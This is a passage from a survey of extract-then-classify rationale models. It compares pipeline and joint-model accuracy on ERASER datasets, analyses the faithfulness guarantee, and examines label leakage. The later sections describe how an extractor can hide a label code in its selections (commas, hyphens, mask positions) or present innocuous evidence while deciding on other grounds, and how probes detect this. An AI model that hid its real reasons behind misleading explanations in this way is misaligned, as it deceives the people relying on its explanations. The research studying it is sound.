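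The brackets also show that the joint model's best run on SST scored 0.84, higher than any run of FRESH's best variant, but its worst scored 0.47, about the same as random guessing. The second jointly trained system was even less reliable, with runs between 0.18 and 0.78 on AGNews. FRESH had a much narrower range on every dataset except evidence inference, where its best variant scored between 0.59 and 0.73.

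### ERASER's results

The results of DeYoung and colleagues in *ERASER* are less favourable to pipelines. Two of the datasets have very short texts. CoS-E consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers. In e-SNLI, the system has to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The scores are macro F1, except for CoS-E, where they are accuracy. Both the pipeline and the joint model of Lei and colleagues trained with human rationales here:

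| Dataset | Full text | BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence inference, full reports | 0.429* | 0.708 | 0.461* |
| BoolQ | 0.471* | 0.544 | 0.381* |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.877 | 0.719* |
| Movie reviews | 0.970 | 0.860 | 0.914 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.344 | 0.477 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.733 | 0.917 |

An asterisk marks a model that used GloVe instead of BERT. GloVe is an older method that represents each word the same way in every context. The joint model with BERT needed too much computing power for the three larger collections, and the full-text model with BERT couldn't process the longest documents.

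The pipeline beats the joint model only on FEVER, evidence inference and BoolQ, the three datasets where the joint model could not use BERT. Its lead on FEVER, 0.877 against 0.719, is therefore weak evidence about which design is better. The older pipeline of Lehman and colleagues is a fairer comparison on these datasets because it also used fixed word representations. It scored 0.691 on FEVER, slightly below the joint model, and 0.471 on evidence inference and 0.411 on BoolQ, both slightly above it. Replacing its components with BERT raised the evidence inference score to 0.708, a far larger change than any from choosing between joint and separate training.

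The joint model outperformed the pipeline on all four datasets where both used BERT. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the pipeline's limit of one sentence may be the reason, since the joint model can choose any set of words. This is plausible for movie reviews, where opinions are spread over the whole text, and for MultiRC, where questions need several sentences. But it can't explain the two largest gaps, on CoS-E and e-SNLI, because for those datasets they trained the pipeline's extractor to select individual words.

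Poor extraction doesn't explain those large losses in label accuracy either, because the pipeline's selections matched what annotators had marked at least as well as the joint model's did. The pipeline's token F1 against human rationales was 0.701 on e-SNLI and 0.519 on CoS-E, compared with 0.692 and 0.331 for the joint model.

Teacher forcing would produce this pattern. The joint model's classifier was trained on what its own extractor selected, while the pipeline's classifier was trained on human rationales and saw the extractor's selections only at test time. The annotation rules for e-SNLI probably made the difference larger. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence for a neutral pair. A classifier trained on these marks can partly infer the label from where the marked words are. The extractor doesn't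 have the label, so it can't reliably reproduce those positions.

This is only a likely explanation, because the two systems also differ in architecture, and a joint extractor can learn to signal the label through which words it selects. Testing the pipeline's classifier on human rationales, or oracle evidence, would separate the classifier's own errors from those caused by the extractor.

The results on BoolQ are poor for every system. A model that gives the same answer to every yes/no question has a macro F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is the share of questions with that answer. For p = 0.615 this is 0.381, the same as the joint model's score, so the joint model probably gave one answer throughout. Flipping a coin would score about 0.49 on the same mix of questions, and the pipeline's 0.544 is only slightly better. The pipeline's rationales overlap little with the human ones (an IoU F1 of 0.052),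 and the one sentence that the classifier receives may not contain the answer.

A model can score well on FEVER without selecting good evidence. When the joint model was trained without human rationales, it selected none of the marked evidence but still scored 0.718. Training with human rationales raised its token F1 to 0.234 but its score only to 0.719. The classifier always receives the claim, and a claim's wording apparently often gives a good idea of whether it is true. So on tasks with queries, part of a pipeline's accuracy may not depend on the rationale.

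Comparing the pipeline with the full-text column shows roughly how much accuracy the pipeline loses. On FEVER, the pipeline scores 0.007 higher, a difference small enough to be chance. On the other four datasets with a BERT-based full-text model, the loss ranges from 0.022 on MultiRC to 0.227 on e-SNLI. The full-text models may be weaker than they could be, because DeYoung and colleagues trained only the top two layers of BERT in them.

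### Later comparisons

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, ran FRESH again as a rival to a method of their own. They used BigBird, a language model that can read up to 4,096 tokens, and selected words with integrated gradients, a more elaborate importance score. They also tried a version of FRESH that learns from human rationales:

| Dataset | Full text | FRESH | FRESH with human rationales |
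|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Movie reviews | 95.3 | 94.0 | 74.8 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 64.5 | 38.4 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 72.9 | 73.4 |

Here FRESH loses 16 points on average, about four times as much as in the original comparison. The two comparisons use partly different datasets and different amounts of text. Chan and colleagues report all their results as averages over rationales of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, and 1% of an SST sentence is less than a fifth of a word. They also used a rough, fast version of integrated gradients with three steps instead of the usual 50, which probably made the selection worse.

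Even so, these results agree with the earlier ones. FRESH loses little on movie reviews and MultiRC passages, which have hundreds of words, but a lot on the three datasets with texts of under 30 words. Its 72.9 on e-SNLI is also close to the BERT-to-BERT pipeline's 0.733, even though the two systems select words and train their classifiers differently.

Several of the scores in the last column look like the result of failed training. The 20.4% on CoS-E is about what guessing would achieve, since each question has five possible answers. On MultiRC, 57% of the test answers are false, so always answering "false" gives a macro F1 of about 36, only slightly below the 38.4 in the table. A2R, a jointly trained pipeline in the same comparison, scored 36.4 in all three runs. Separate training is easier than joint training, but apparently it can fail too.

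Chan and colleagues' method keeps much more of the accuracy. The version that uses separate models to extract the rationale and predict the label, and trains for both faithful and plausible rationales, stays within about two points of the full-text model on all five datasets. It does this by letting the model that predicts the label read the whole text. Training encourages that model to rely on the rationale, but nothing prevents it from using the rest, so the user loses the pipeline's assurance that the label depends only on the rationale.

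In these results, closer agreement with human rationales did not reliably make the labels more accurate. When human rationales raised FRESH's token F1 on movie reviews from 48 to 90, its classification score fell by 19 points. DeYoung and colleagues likewise saw no strong link between agreement and accuracy when they added human rationales to the joint model's training. By contrast, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two when models learn a task from only a few examples. These findings are compatible, because a text that is hard to understand will lead to both wrong labels and wrong extracts. Accuracy and agreement can therefore be correlated even if improving the extracts would not improve the labels.

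In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) trained the extractor and classifier jointly and measured how much accuracy fell when the classifier received only the rationale. They used IMDB movie reviews, cut to the first 256 tokens, and had the extractor keep about 10% of each. A standard BERT model was 91.4% accurate on the full text and 91.2% on the rationale, a difference well within the variation between runs. Smaller versions of BERT lost 0.8 and 1.4 points.

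Ten percent of a 256-token IMDB input is about 26 tokens, far more than the three words left from an SST sentence. Both tasks are about sentiment, so the much smaller loss on IMDB fits the idea that the absolute amount of text matters more than the percentage. IMDB is also easy for a pipeline, since one clear opinion is usually enough to determine the label. Dai and Goebel's experiments don't include fact-checking or trial reports, where the classifier needs one specific piece of evidence.

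Accuracy fell much more in their image experiments, and the loss depended more clearly on the model. The extractor kept 15% of the small patches in each image, and the classifier sorted the image into one of ten categories. Compared with using whole images, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.4% with the largest model, from 98.1% to 88.9% with the middle one, and from 96.8% to 79.7% with the smallest. Since all three were nearly equally good on whole images, the smaller models were evidently much worse at learning what to select. The smallest model reached 96.0% when it could keep 75% of each image.

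Dai and Goebel attribute this to a circular problem in joint training. The extractor needs a working classifier to learn which selections are useful, while the classifier needs useful selections to learn the task. They improved the smaller models by training them to imitate a larger one that had already learned the task, which raised the smallest image model's accuracy from 79.7% to 93.6%. Imitating only the larger model's selections gave 93.0%, but imitating only its predictions lowered accuracy to 65%. On IMDB, the smaller models trained this way beat their own full-text versions by 1.7 and 1.5 points, probably because the full-text versions had no larger model to imitate.

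They also tried removing the joint part of the training, so that the extractor and the classifier each learned only from the larger model. This is close to FRESH, with the larger model as the support model. Accuracy on the ten-category images fell from 96.8% to 96.7% for the middle model and from 93.6% to 92.8% for the smallest. Training the two models separately lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point once the extractor had good targets to learn from.

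## What the design guarantees about faithfulness

A pipeline is usually somewhat less accurate than a model that reads the full text, but it offers a guarantee about which text the classifier used. The proof takes two lines, though the guarantee is narrower than it sounds in some papers.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let x and x′ be two texts with the same query q, and let h and h′ be the masks that the extractor produces for them. If the selected text is the same, the label is the same:

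If h ⊙ x = h′ ⊙ x′, then m_p(h ⊙ x, q) = m_p(h′ ⊙ x′, q), because m_p receives the same input both times.

The pipeline's output m(x, q) is m_p(h ⊙ x, q), and likewise for x′, so m(x, q) = m(x′, q).

Unselected words can therefore affect the label only by changing what the extractor selects. Suppose someone rewrites the liraglutide report so that the drug fails on every other measure. If the extractor still selects the proinsulin sentence, the label is still "significantly decreased".

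Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call this property consistency in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, and measure it as the probability that a random text with the same explanation as x also gets the same label as x. For a pipeline, that probability is 1. They also define a stronger property, sufficiency, which differs from the *ERASER* score of the same name. Sufficiency requires that if "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photo "savannah", every photo with a zebra gets that label, even if the system explains some of them by a baobab tree instead.

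Pipelines don't guarantee the stronger property that every report containing the displayed sentence would get the same label. Another report could contain the same proinsulin sentence, but the extractor might select a different sentence from that report, and the label could change.

Consistency is also easy to achieve, since even an extractor that selects the whole text or picks sentences at random has it. But it is hard to confirm by observation. Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer that highlights every word of a movie review. Its true consistency is 1, but their estimate was 0.0 because no two reviews had the same explanation, which left nothing to compare. They prove that sampling can't verify consistency when every explanation is different. Sentences in trial reports rarely repeat word for word, so confidence in a pipeline's guarantee has to come from how it is built.

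Some papers state the guarantee too strongly. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls it "certification of exclusion" and describes it as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) repeats the claim. But Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, had already given a counterexample, a sentiment model that follows these rules:

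| The text contains | Extractor selects | Score (0 = negative, 1 = positive) |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" without either word | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0.5 |

From "The movie was very good", the extractor selects only "very" as the rationale. It doesn't select "good", but without that word it would have selected nothing and the score would have been 0.5. The model is still consistent, since every text with the rationale "very" scores 1. The proof rules out only a direct contribution from "good" to the classifier's input.

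### The conditions it depends on

The proof assumes the classifier receives exactly the text the user sees, plus the query. A system can violate this assumption even if its diagram shows two separate stages.

The first requirement for faithfulness is hard selection, where each word is either passed to the classifier unchanged or removed. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, tested one model that instead multiplies each word's vector by a number between 0 and 1 and counts the word as selected if the number isn't zero. The extractor computes these numbers from the full text, so two texts with the same selected words can have different multipliers, and the classifier can give them different labels.

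The extractor and classifier must also not share hidden states, the vectors a network computes from its input. DeYoung and colleagues call models with hard selection "inherently faithful", but they add in a footnote in *ERASER* that this assumes the two parts are independent. To save computing time, a designer might run BERT once over the whole report and use its output for both tasks. The classifier would then receive vectors that depend on the whole report. Sharing parameters is less serious, because they are fixed after training and the same input still gives the same output. But it ties the training of the two models together, which could make it easier for a private code to develop between them. The pipelines in *ERASER* share no parameters.

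Even when the extractor and classifier are separate networks, the classifier must take the rationale's raw words as its input. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", the extractor's vector for "superb" may contain information about "drags". If the classifier receives that vector instead of the word, it can use the complaint even though "drags" isn't in the rationale.

Positions can leak information too. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) writes the rationale as [m₁x₁, …, mₙxₙ], where each m is 0 or 1. This common notation keeps a slot for every word of the original text, so a program that follows it literally gives the classifier the document's length and the position of each selected word. The proof then still holds for the masked sequence as a whole, but not for the selected words alone. The same sentence could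 get one label near the start of a report and another near the end. Marking each gap with an ellipsis reveals less, but still shows where the extractor skipped text.

Finally, the classifier has to be deterministic. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. If the classifier does this, the same rationale guarantees only the same probability for each label.

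A simple way to meet the conditions on what passes between the models is to save the selected words as plain text, with no gaps where words were left out, and give the classifier only that text and the query. The classifier still receives the number and order of the words, but the user can see both.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't explain the choice of rationale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that FRESH identifies the part of the document that the classifier used, but "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected". They add that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses the rationale.

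The classifier may depend on only a small part of the rationale. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a beer review model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If the rationale also includes words of real praise, the user will assume that the praise determined the label. Running the classifier on every subset of the rationale would show which words were enough by themselves, but a 30-word rationale has more than a billion subsets. Whether a much faster method exists is an open question.

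The classifier may also ignore the rationale because the most common label or the query is enough. On FEVER, where the query is a claim, the claim alone often seems to be enough. Camburu and colleagues found that their beer review model could select nothing and still return a default score, for example on sentences unrelated to beer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanations that reflect a model's decision process from explanations that the prediction causally depends on. The second kind has to exist before the prediction, as it does in a pipeline, but a classifier that answers from the query alone doesn't depend on the rationale in any useful sense. Running the classifier with the query and an empty rationale is an easy way to check for this.

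The guarantee covers only the pipeline's own classifier, so FRESH's rationales are not guaranteed to be faithful to the support model that scored the words. This matters if an organization makes its decisions with a full-text model and uses a pipeline to explain them. If the SST scores of the full-text model (0.90) and FRESH (0.81) were accuracies, the two models would disagree on between 9% and 29% of the sentences. Where they disagree, the pipeline's rationale supports a different label from the one the organization used. Even where they agree, the full-text model may have relied on other parts of the text.

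Faithfulness does not guarantee plausibility. In the crowdworker study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the joint model's contiguous rationales for MultiRC chose the right label 57% of the time, compared with 65% for random spans. The design guarantees the faithfulness of these rationales even though they were less useful to people than random text.

### The argument against opaque extractors

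Zheng and colleagues argue that these gaps undermine the whole design. A pipeline is meant to make a black box easier to understand, but if nobody understands the extractor, the design only moves the problem there. Everyone already accepts that the classifier can be a black box, so Zheng and colleagues question whether any part of the model is interpretable if the extractor is one too.

They support this with a constructed case. An ordinary classifier, c′, learns to classify full reviews. An extractor then selects the first word of a review if c′ predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A second classifier, c, learns to reproduce the prediction of c′ from the selected words, which only requires counting them. The pipeline is as accurate as c′ and the guarantee holds, but the rationale doesn't explain the decision, which c′ made from the full text.

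A one-word rationale would look suspicious, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version, whose extractor selects the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on what c′ predicts. A single neural network could learn to reproduce both c′ and this selection rule, and the result would look like any other pipeline. Jacovi and Goldberg describe related failures, in which the rationale carries a hidden signal or the extractor steers the classifier toward a decision the extractor has already made.

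*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), an earlier proposal, has the extractor explicitly predict the label before selecting text, and trains it to leave no useful evidence unselected. Zheng and colleagues argue that the extractor could select all the evidence and still include its one- or two-word signal. If the classifier used only the signal, the other evidence would just make the rationale look more convincing.

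FRESH is close to the disguised version because its support model reads the full text and can favour words that fit its own prediction. But FRESH's final classifier learns from the true labels instead of the support model's predictions. The fixed rationale length also prevents the extractor from signalling through the number of words.

The constructed case proves that a pipeline can satisfy the guarantee without explaining anything, but it doesn't show how often trained pipelines do this. In related experiments, Zheng and colleagues examined whether people can understand how an extractor selects evidence.

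They trained two joint models on a version of SST with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. One was the model with multipliers between 0 and 1, and the other used REINFORCE, like the model of Lei and colleagues. They then replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives in the test sentences with close synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". To find these, they used BERT to generate 30 words that would fit the sentence and filtered them with a dictionary of synonyms. Graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

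The rationale should therefore rarely have changed, especially since Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the model's prediction the same. It often did:

| | Model with multipliers | REINFORCE model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Selection changes located at the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

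The more accurate model was less stable. In the REINFORCE model, most changes affected the replaced word itself, which is fairly easy to understand. In the other model, about 70% affected different words, often five or more words away.

These results show that the extractors are hard to predict, but not that they make hidden decisions. If several words in a sentence are each enough to determine the label, an extractor might switch between them for no important reason. The measure is also strict for the model with multipliers, because a word counts as newly selected even if its multiplier rises only slightly above zero. Both models were small, with about 7.3 million parameters, and selected individual words from single sentences, and neither was a separately trained pipeline.

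Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could learn an extractor's behaviour from examples. Graduate students with machine learning experience saw ten sentence pairs, along with the words the model had selected before and after a replacement. They then tried to tell the model's actual selections from false ones in 20 new pairs, and got 45 of 80 answers right, or 56%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, so there is no good evidence that the students had learned anything. But the sample is small, and the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 65%.

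*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar test to explanations that have no structural guarantee. Predictor models tried to anticipate what a language model would do on related inputs, and their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when they could read the language model's explanations of its own answers. For the best language models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. An explanation can evidently help an observer predict a model's behaviour even without a guarantee about what the model used.

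### What a narrow guarantee is good for

Defenders of pipelines can reply that a user doesn't need to understand the extractor to benefit from the guarantee. Jacovi and Goldberg, who criticize the design, list disputing a decision as one use of a rationale. A person can object that the model "wrongly ignored" a passage, or that the selected passage should have led to a different outcome. The doctor can likewise reject a label that rests on the wrong sentence without knowing why the extractor chose it.

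Zheng and colleagues say that accepting an unexplained rationale is no better than accepting an unexplained prediction. But the doctor can read the proinsulin sentence and decide for herself whether it answers her question. This reply is strong for trial reports, where one sentence can state the result, but much weaker for three words from a movie review, which a reader can't properly assess without the rest of the review.

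The argument also applies less to some extractors, because the constructed case requires one that reads the whole text before it selects. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, the extractor scores each sentence separately, so it can't work out a label from the whole report and then choose a sentence to signal it. Deleting an unselected sentence can't change the label either, because the selected sentence still has the highest score. The extractor may still be biased, for instance toward sentences that report significant results, and the user would not learn this from a single rationale.

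The value of this narrow guarantee depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of a faithfulness test should take into account what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and why. Its case study is adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. If a lender used a two-stage pipeline for these decisions, knowing which passage the classifier received would help an applicant correct a mistake in her file. But the passage couldn't prove that the lender had ignored her sex or age, because the extractor would have read the whole file.

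### Why the sufficiency score is uninformative

The sufficiency score from *ERASER*, m(x)_j − m(r)_j, cannot measure a pipeline's faithfulness because it is always exactly 0. A pipeline's prediction for the full text is its classifier's prediction for the rationale, so the two terms are equal. Even a pipeline that selected sentences at random would get this apparently excellent score. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still treats sufficiency as a key metric, and it is informative for a model that reads the full text, because the rationale may not reproduce that model's prediction.

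*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* proposes testing the rationale by running the whole pipeline again with the rationale as its input. If the prediction changes, the rationale wasn't sufficient. The "very good" example fails this test. The full sentence scores 1, but when the input is only "very", the extractor selects nothing and the score is 0.5. Giving the full text directly to the classifier wouldn't be a useful test, because the classifier has trained only on extracts.

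Camburu and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the extractor must select exactly the same words the second time. They treat a pass as proof that the unselected words contributed nothing, but it shows only that deleting all of those words leaves the label unchanged. Take the extractor that selects one word for a positive review and two for a negative one. If c′ also predicts "positive" for the first word alone, the extractor selects that word again and the pipeline passes. Replacing the rest of the review with harsh criticism could still change the label.

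The test also requires an extractor that can choose how much text to select. If the extractor must select exactly one sentence, rerunning it on that sentence will always return the same sentence, so the pipeline passes regardless of how it made its original choice. An extractor that always keeps 20% of its input will select only 12 words from a 60-word rationale, so it fails the stricter version of the test even if the original rationale contained all the evidence.

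## How the choice of text can give away the label

If the extractor tends to select different kinds of text for different labels, the classifier can learn to predict the label from which text was selected, regardless of what the text means. Information about the label that comes from this selection is called label leakage. It doesn't break the formal guarantee, because the classifier still has no access to unselected text. But a user who judges the rationale by its meaning will misunderstand how the system reached the label.

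### How much information a choice can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of ten sentences can convey up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, which is more than the 1 bit needed for a two-way label or the roughly 1.6 bits needed for the three-way label for trial reports. Longer texts allow more choices, so picking one sentence out of 156, the average for trial reports in *ERASER*, can convey up to 7.3 bits. Picking three words from a 17-word SST sentence can convey up to 9.4 bits, because there are 680 ways to do it.

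These figures are upper limits. The extractor doesn't have the true label at test time, so it can pass on only its own prediction. The classifier also has to be able to detect which choice the extractor made. If it receives one sentence as plain text, the input doesn't show whether that sentence came fourth or ninth in the review, so any code has to use something visible in the sentence.

Requiring the extractor to select sentences from the input is a weak restriction. Suppose that half of all sentences contain a comma, regardless of the label, and that a pipeline has learned a code in which a comma means "positive" and no comma means "negative". Given a ten-sentence review, the extractor infers from the seventh sentence, which praises the acting, that the review is positive. It then selects the second sentence, "We saw it on a Friday, after dinner." The classifier detects the comma and outputs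 "positive". If commas are spread independently over the sentences, only one in 1,024 ten-sentence reviews lacks the kind of sentence that the extractor needs. The pipeline is therefore almost exactly as accurate as the extractor would be if it classified the full review itself, but the sentence that the user gets as an explanation contains no evidence for the label.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

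In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale like this a Trojan explanation, because it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They describe three kinds.

The mask, which marks the words the extractor selects, can reveal the label by itself. An extractor might select text near the beginning for one label and near the end for another, or more than half of the words for one label and fewer for the other. The classifier can then recover the label from this pattern and ignore the words.

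A Trojan can also use an arbitrary mapping from words or characters to labels, like the comma code. Jacovi and Goldberg's other examples include the number of capital letters and the distance between dashes.

Finally, one label can become the default. The extractor selects real evidence for every label except one, and the classifier learns to give the remaining label whenever it finds no evidence. With trial reports, an extractor could select a result sentence when the outcome significantly increased or decreased, and a sentence about recruitment otherwise. The classifier would then learn to predict "no significant difference" whenever it sees a recruitment sentence.

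Users can often notice a Trojan because the displayed text makes no sense as evidence. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a user may then reject a prediction that the system reached on reasonable grounds.

Their other failure, the dominant selector, is harder to notice. Here the extractor chooses a label from one part of the text, then selects a different part that will lead the classifier to the same label. Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The extractor was trained on human rationales, and the pipeline wrongly labels the review negative. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But annotators avoid marking "Iran" as a reason because it would look prejudiced. So the extractor chooses "negative"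 because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the evidence. If the film were about Hawaii, the pipeline would label the review positive.

The rationale in this example looks like an innocent mistake about one word, and nothing in it would lead the user to suspect that the country mattered. The classifier doesn't need a secret code, because "disappointed" ordinarily suggests a negative review.

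Jacovi and Goldberg also compare two hypothetical pipelines that label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word "nice", while the other selects enough text to summarize the review. The single word doesn't help a user check whether the product's sturdiness affected the label. The extractor that selected it may have already determined the label, using evidence it didn't pass to the classifier. Selecting a summary leaves more of the decision to the classifier, although Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this design can't guarantee it.

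### How joint training can produce a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour a code even if nobody designs one. Their proof covers systems that reward accurate predictions and penalise each selected unit, as Lei and colleagues' training objective does. If the text fully determines the label and there are at least as many units as labels, the best possible solution selects at most one unit per text. The extractor classifies the text itself and uses a different position in the mask for each label. Real evidence might take several words, which would bring a larger penalty than the code.

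The proof assumes that the classifier can see the position of each selected unit, as it can when a special token fills every gap. It doesn't apply directly to a pipeline that passes on the selected text without these tokens. The proof also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

Training came close in one of their experiments. They trained an existing joint system called L2X on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and let it select a single pixel per image. Its classifier identified the digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. The value of a single pixel reveals very little about the digit, but its location is one of 784 and can carry 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

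In text, a code can start by accident. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a beer review with a negative rating for aroma. An annotator had marked a phrase about stale cereal grains as the evidence, but a jointly trained model selected only a hyphen, and its classifier still gave the correct label.

In an invented example, 500 positive and 500 negative reviews all contain hyphens, so the presence of a hyphen doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the extractor might happen to select a hyphen in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. The classifier then learns that an extracted hyphen means a 60% chance of "negative". This makes a hyphen a slightly better choice for negative reviews and a slightly worse one for positive reviews, so the extractor shifts to selecting hyphens in 150 negative reviews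 and 20 positive ones. An extracted hyphen now means an 88% chance of "negative", and the next adjustment goes further in the same direction.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that this can happen with clean data. The extractor creates the misleading correlation by deciding where a pattern appears, so a pattern can be independent of the label in the full reviews and still depend on it in the extracts. Other work on misleading correlations attributes them to the dataset, for example when most reviews of one brand are negative. Liu, Niu and colleagues give the example of a positive review for which the model selected only a full stop. Both papers acknowledge that their examples are cherry-picked, so the examples don't show how common such codes are.

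The 2025 paper also includes an experiment on beer aroma, in which the extractor learned to select 10% of each review without regard for the label. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the first classifier had learned meaningless patterns.

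The 58% probably underestimates how much information the fragments contain, since that classifier had never trained on fragments. The 95% also didn't carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that the classifier had memorized much of the training data. Memorization is still a problem in joint training, where the extractor learns from the classifier's performance on the training reviews. An extractor that selected text at random would score almost perfectly, so training would do little to teach it to select evidence.

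To detect such patterns, Liu and colleagues train an attacker, another extractor that selects text to make the classifier give the wrong label. If the classifier treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, and the classifier will label the review positive. They prove that such an attacker exists whenever the classifier relies on a pattern unrelated to the label in the original data. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the classifier relies on such a pattern. Many negative reviews contain some real praise, and a sound classifier that receives only the praise will also label them positive.

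### Probing trained pipelines

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether leakage occurs in practice. They trained a separate model, a probe, to predict a pipeline's decision from the mask alone, without any of the words. They applied it to Lei and colleagues' joint model, to another joint model that uses the reparameterization trick, and to FRESH. The figures are percentages, and a dash means that training failed or that they report no result:

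| Dataset | Random guess | Lei and colleagues' model | Other joint model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two labels) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (20 discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The masks nearly always leak some information about the decision. FRESH, which trains its two stages separately, leaks less than the joint models on AGNews and, by a large margin, on the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB. It leaks more than they do on evidence inference and 20News, so separate training doesn't always reduce leakage.

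Most of these amounts are small compared with the 1 bit in a mask that fully encodes a two-way label. If both labels are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, 52.2% accuracy on SST-2 corresponds to about 0.001 bits, 59.7% to 0.03 bits and the joint model's 69.1% on IMDB to 0.11 bits. But a probe detects only the codes it learns, so its score is a lower bound on the leakage.

A second probe tested for arbitrary mappings. It received nothing but the length of the rationale, the number of capital letters, and counts of characters such as commas, full stops and dashes. Since punctuation might differ between labels anyway, Jacovi and Goldberg compared the results with a probe that used the same counts from the full text:

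| Dataset | Full text | Lei and colleagues' model | Other joint model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

The decision was slightly easier to predict from every rationale than from the full text. The gain was 1.2 to 3.6 points for FRESH and 4.0 to 6.6 points for Lei and colleagues' model.

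Jacovi and Goldberg note that their result shows only that nothing in the design prevents a classifier from using these signals, not that any classifier does. A probe can also beat chance when the extractor is selecting only evidence. Reviewers often put their verdict at the end, and if they do so more often when they are angry, such an extractor will produce different masks for the two labels. In news items, capital letters mostly belong to names, and the relevant sentences in sports and technology reports contain different numbers of capitals. The mask also reveals the length of the text, which may vary by topic.

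The random-guess column is also an easy baseline to beat, because it assumes that the pipeline gives each label equally often. If the scores are accuracies and a pipeline labels 52% of SST-2 sentences positive, a probe can reach 52% by always answering "positive". FRESH's result on SST-2 is therefore hardly evidence of leakage, although its 35.4% on AGNews is harder to dismiss.

Changing the signal would be a more direct test than predicting the label from it. To test for a mask code, one could keep the mask, replace the selected words with neutral ones, and check whether the classifier's label stays the same more often than its default answer would explain.

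### A definition of leakage

A probe finds any relationship between the selection and the label, including harmless ones. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the problem more exactly in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call it encoding and reserve "label leakage" for explanation methods that receive the true label as an input.

Let v be a set of positions in the text, and let a be the words at those positions. Let E_v be 1 if the extractor selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise. The rationale encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

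P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right side is the probability of label y among all texts with these words in these positions. The left side is the probability among only those texts where the extractor also selected them. Suppose that 60% of reviews with "disappointed" in a given position are negative, but that 95% are negative when the extractor selects the word. The word alone supports 60% confidence in a negative label, and the extractor's choice raises that to 95%. If the two sides are always equal, the user can treat the selected words as all the evidence for the label.

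This definition covers codes and dominant selectors, and a subtler case that Jethani and colleagues had identified, in which one piece of information determines which other piece matters. In their example, a patient with chest pain has a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An extractor can use the troponin value to choose the right image and then leave the value out of the extracted evidence. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training with a penalty for each selected unit favours this omission.

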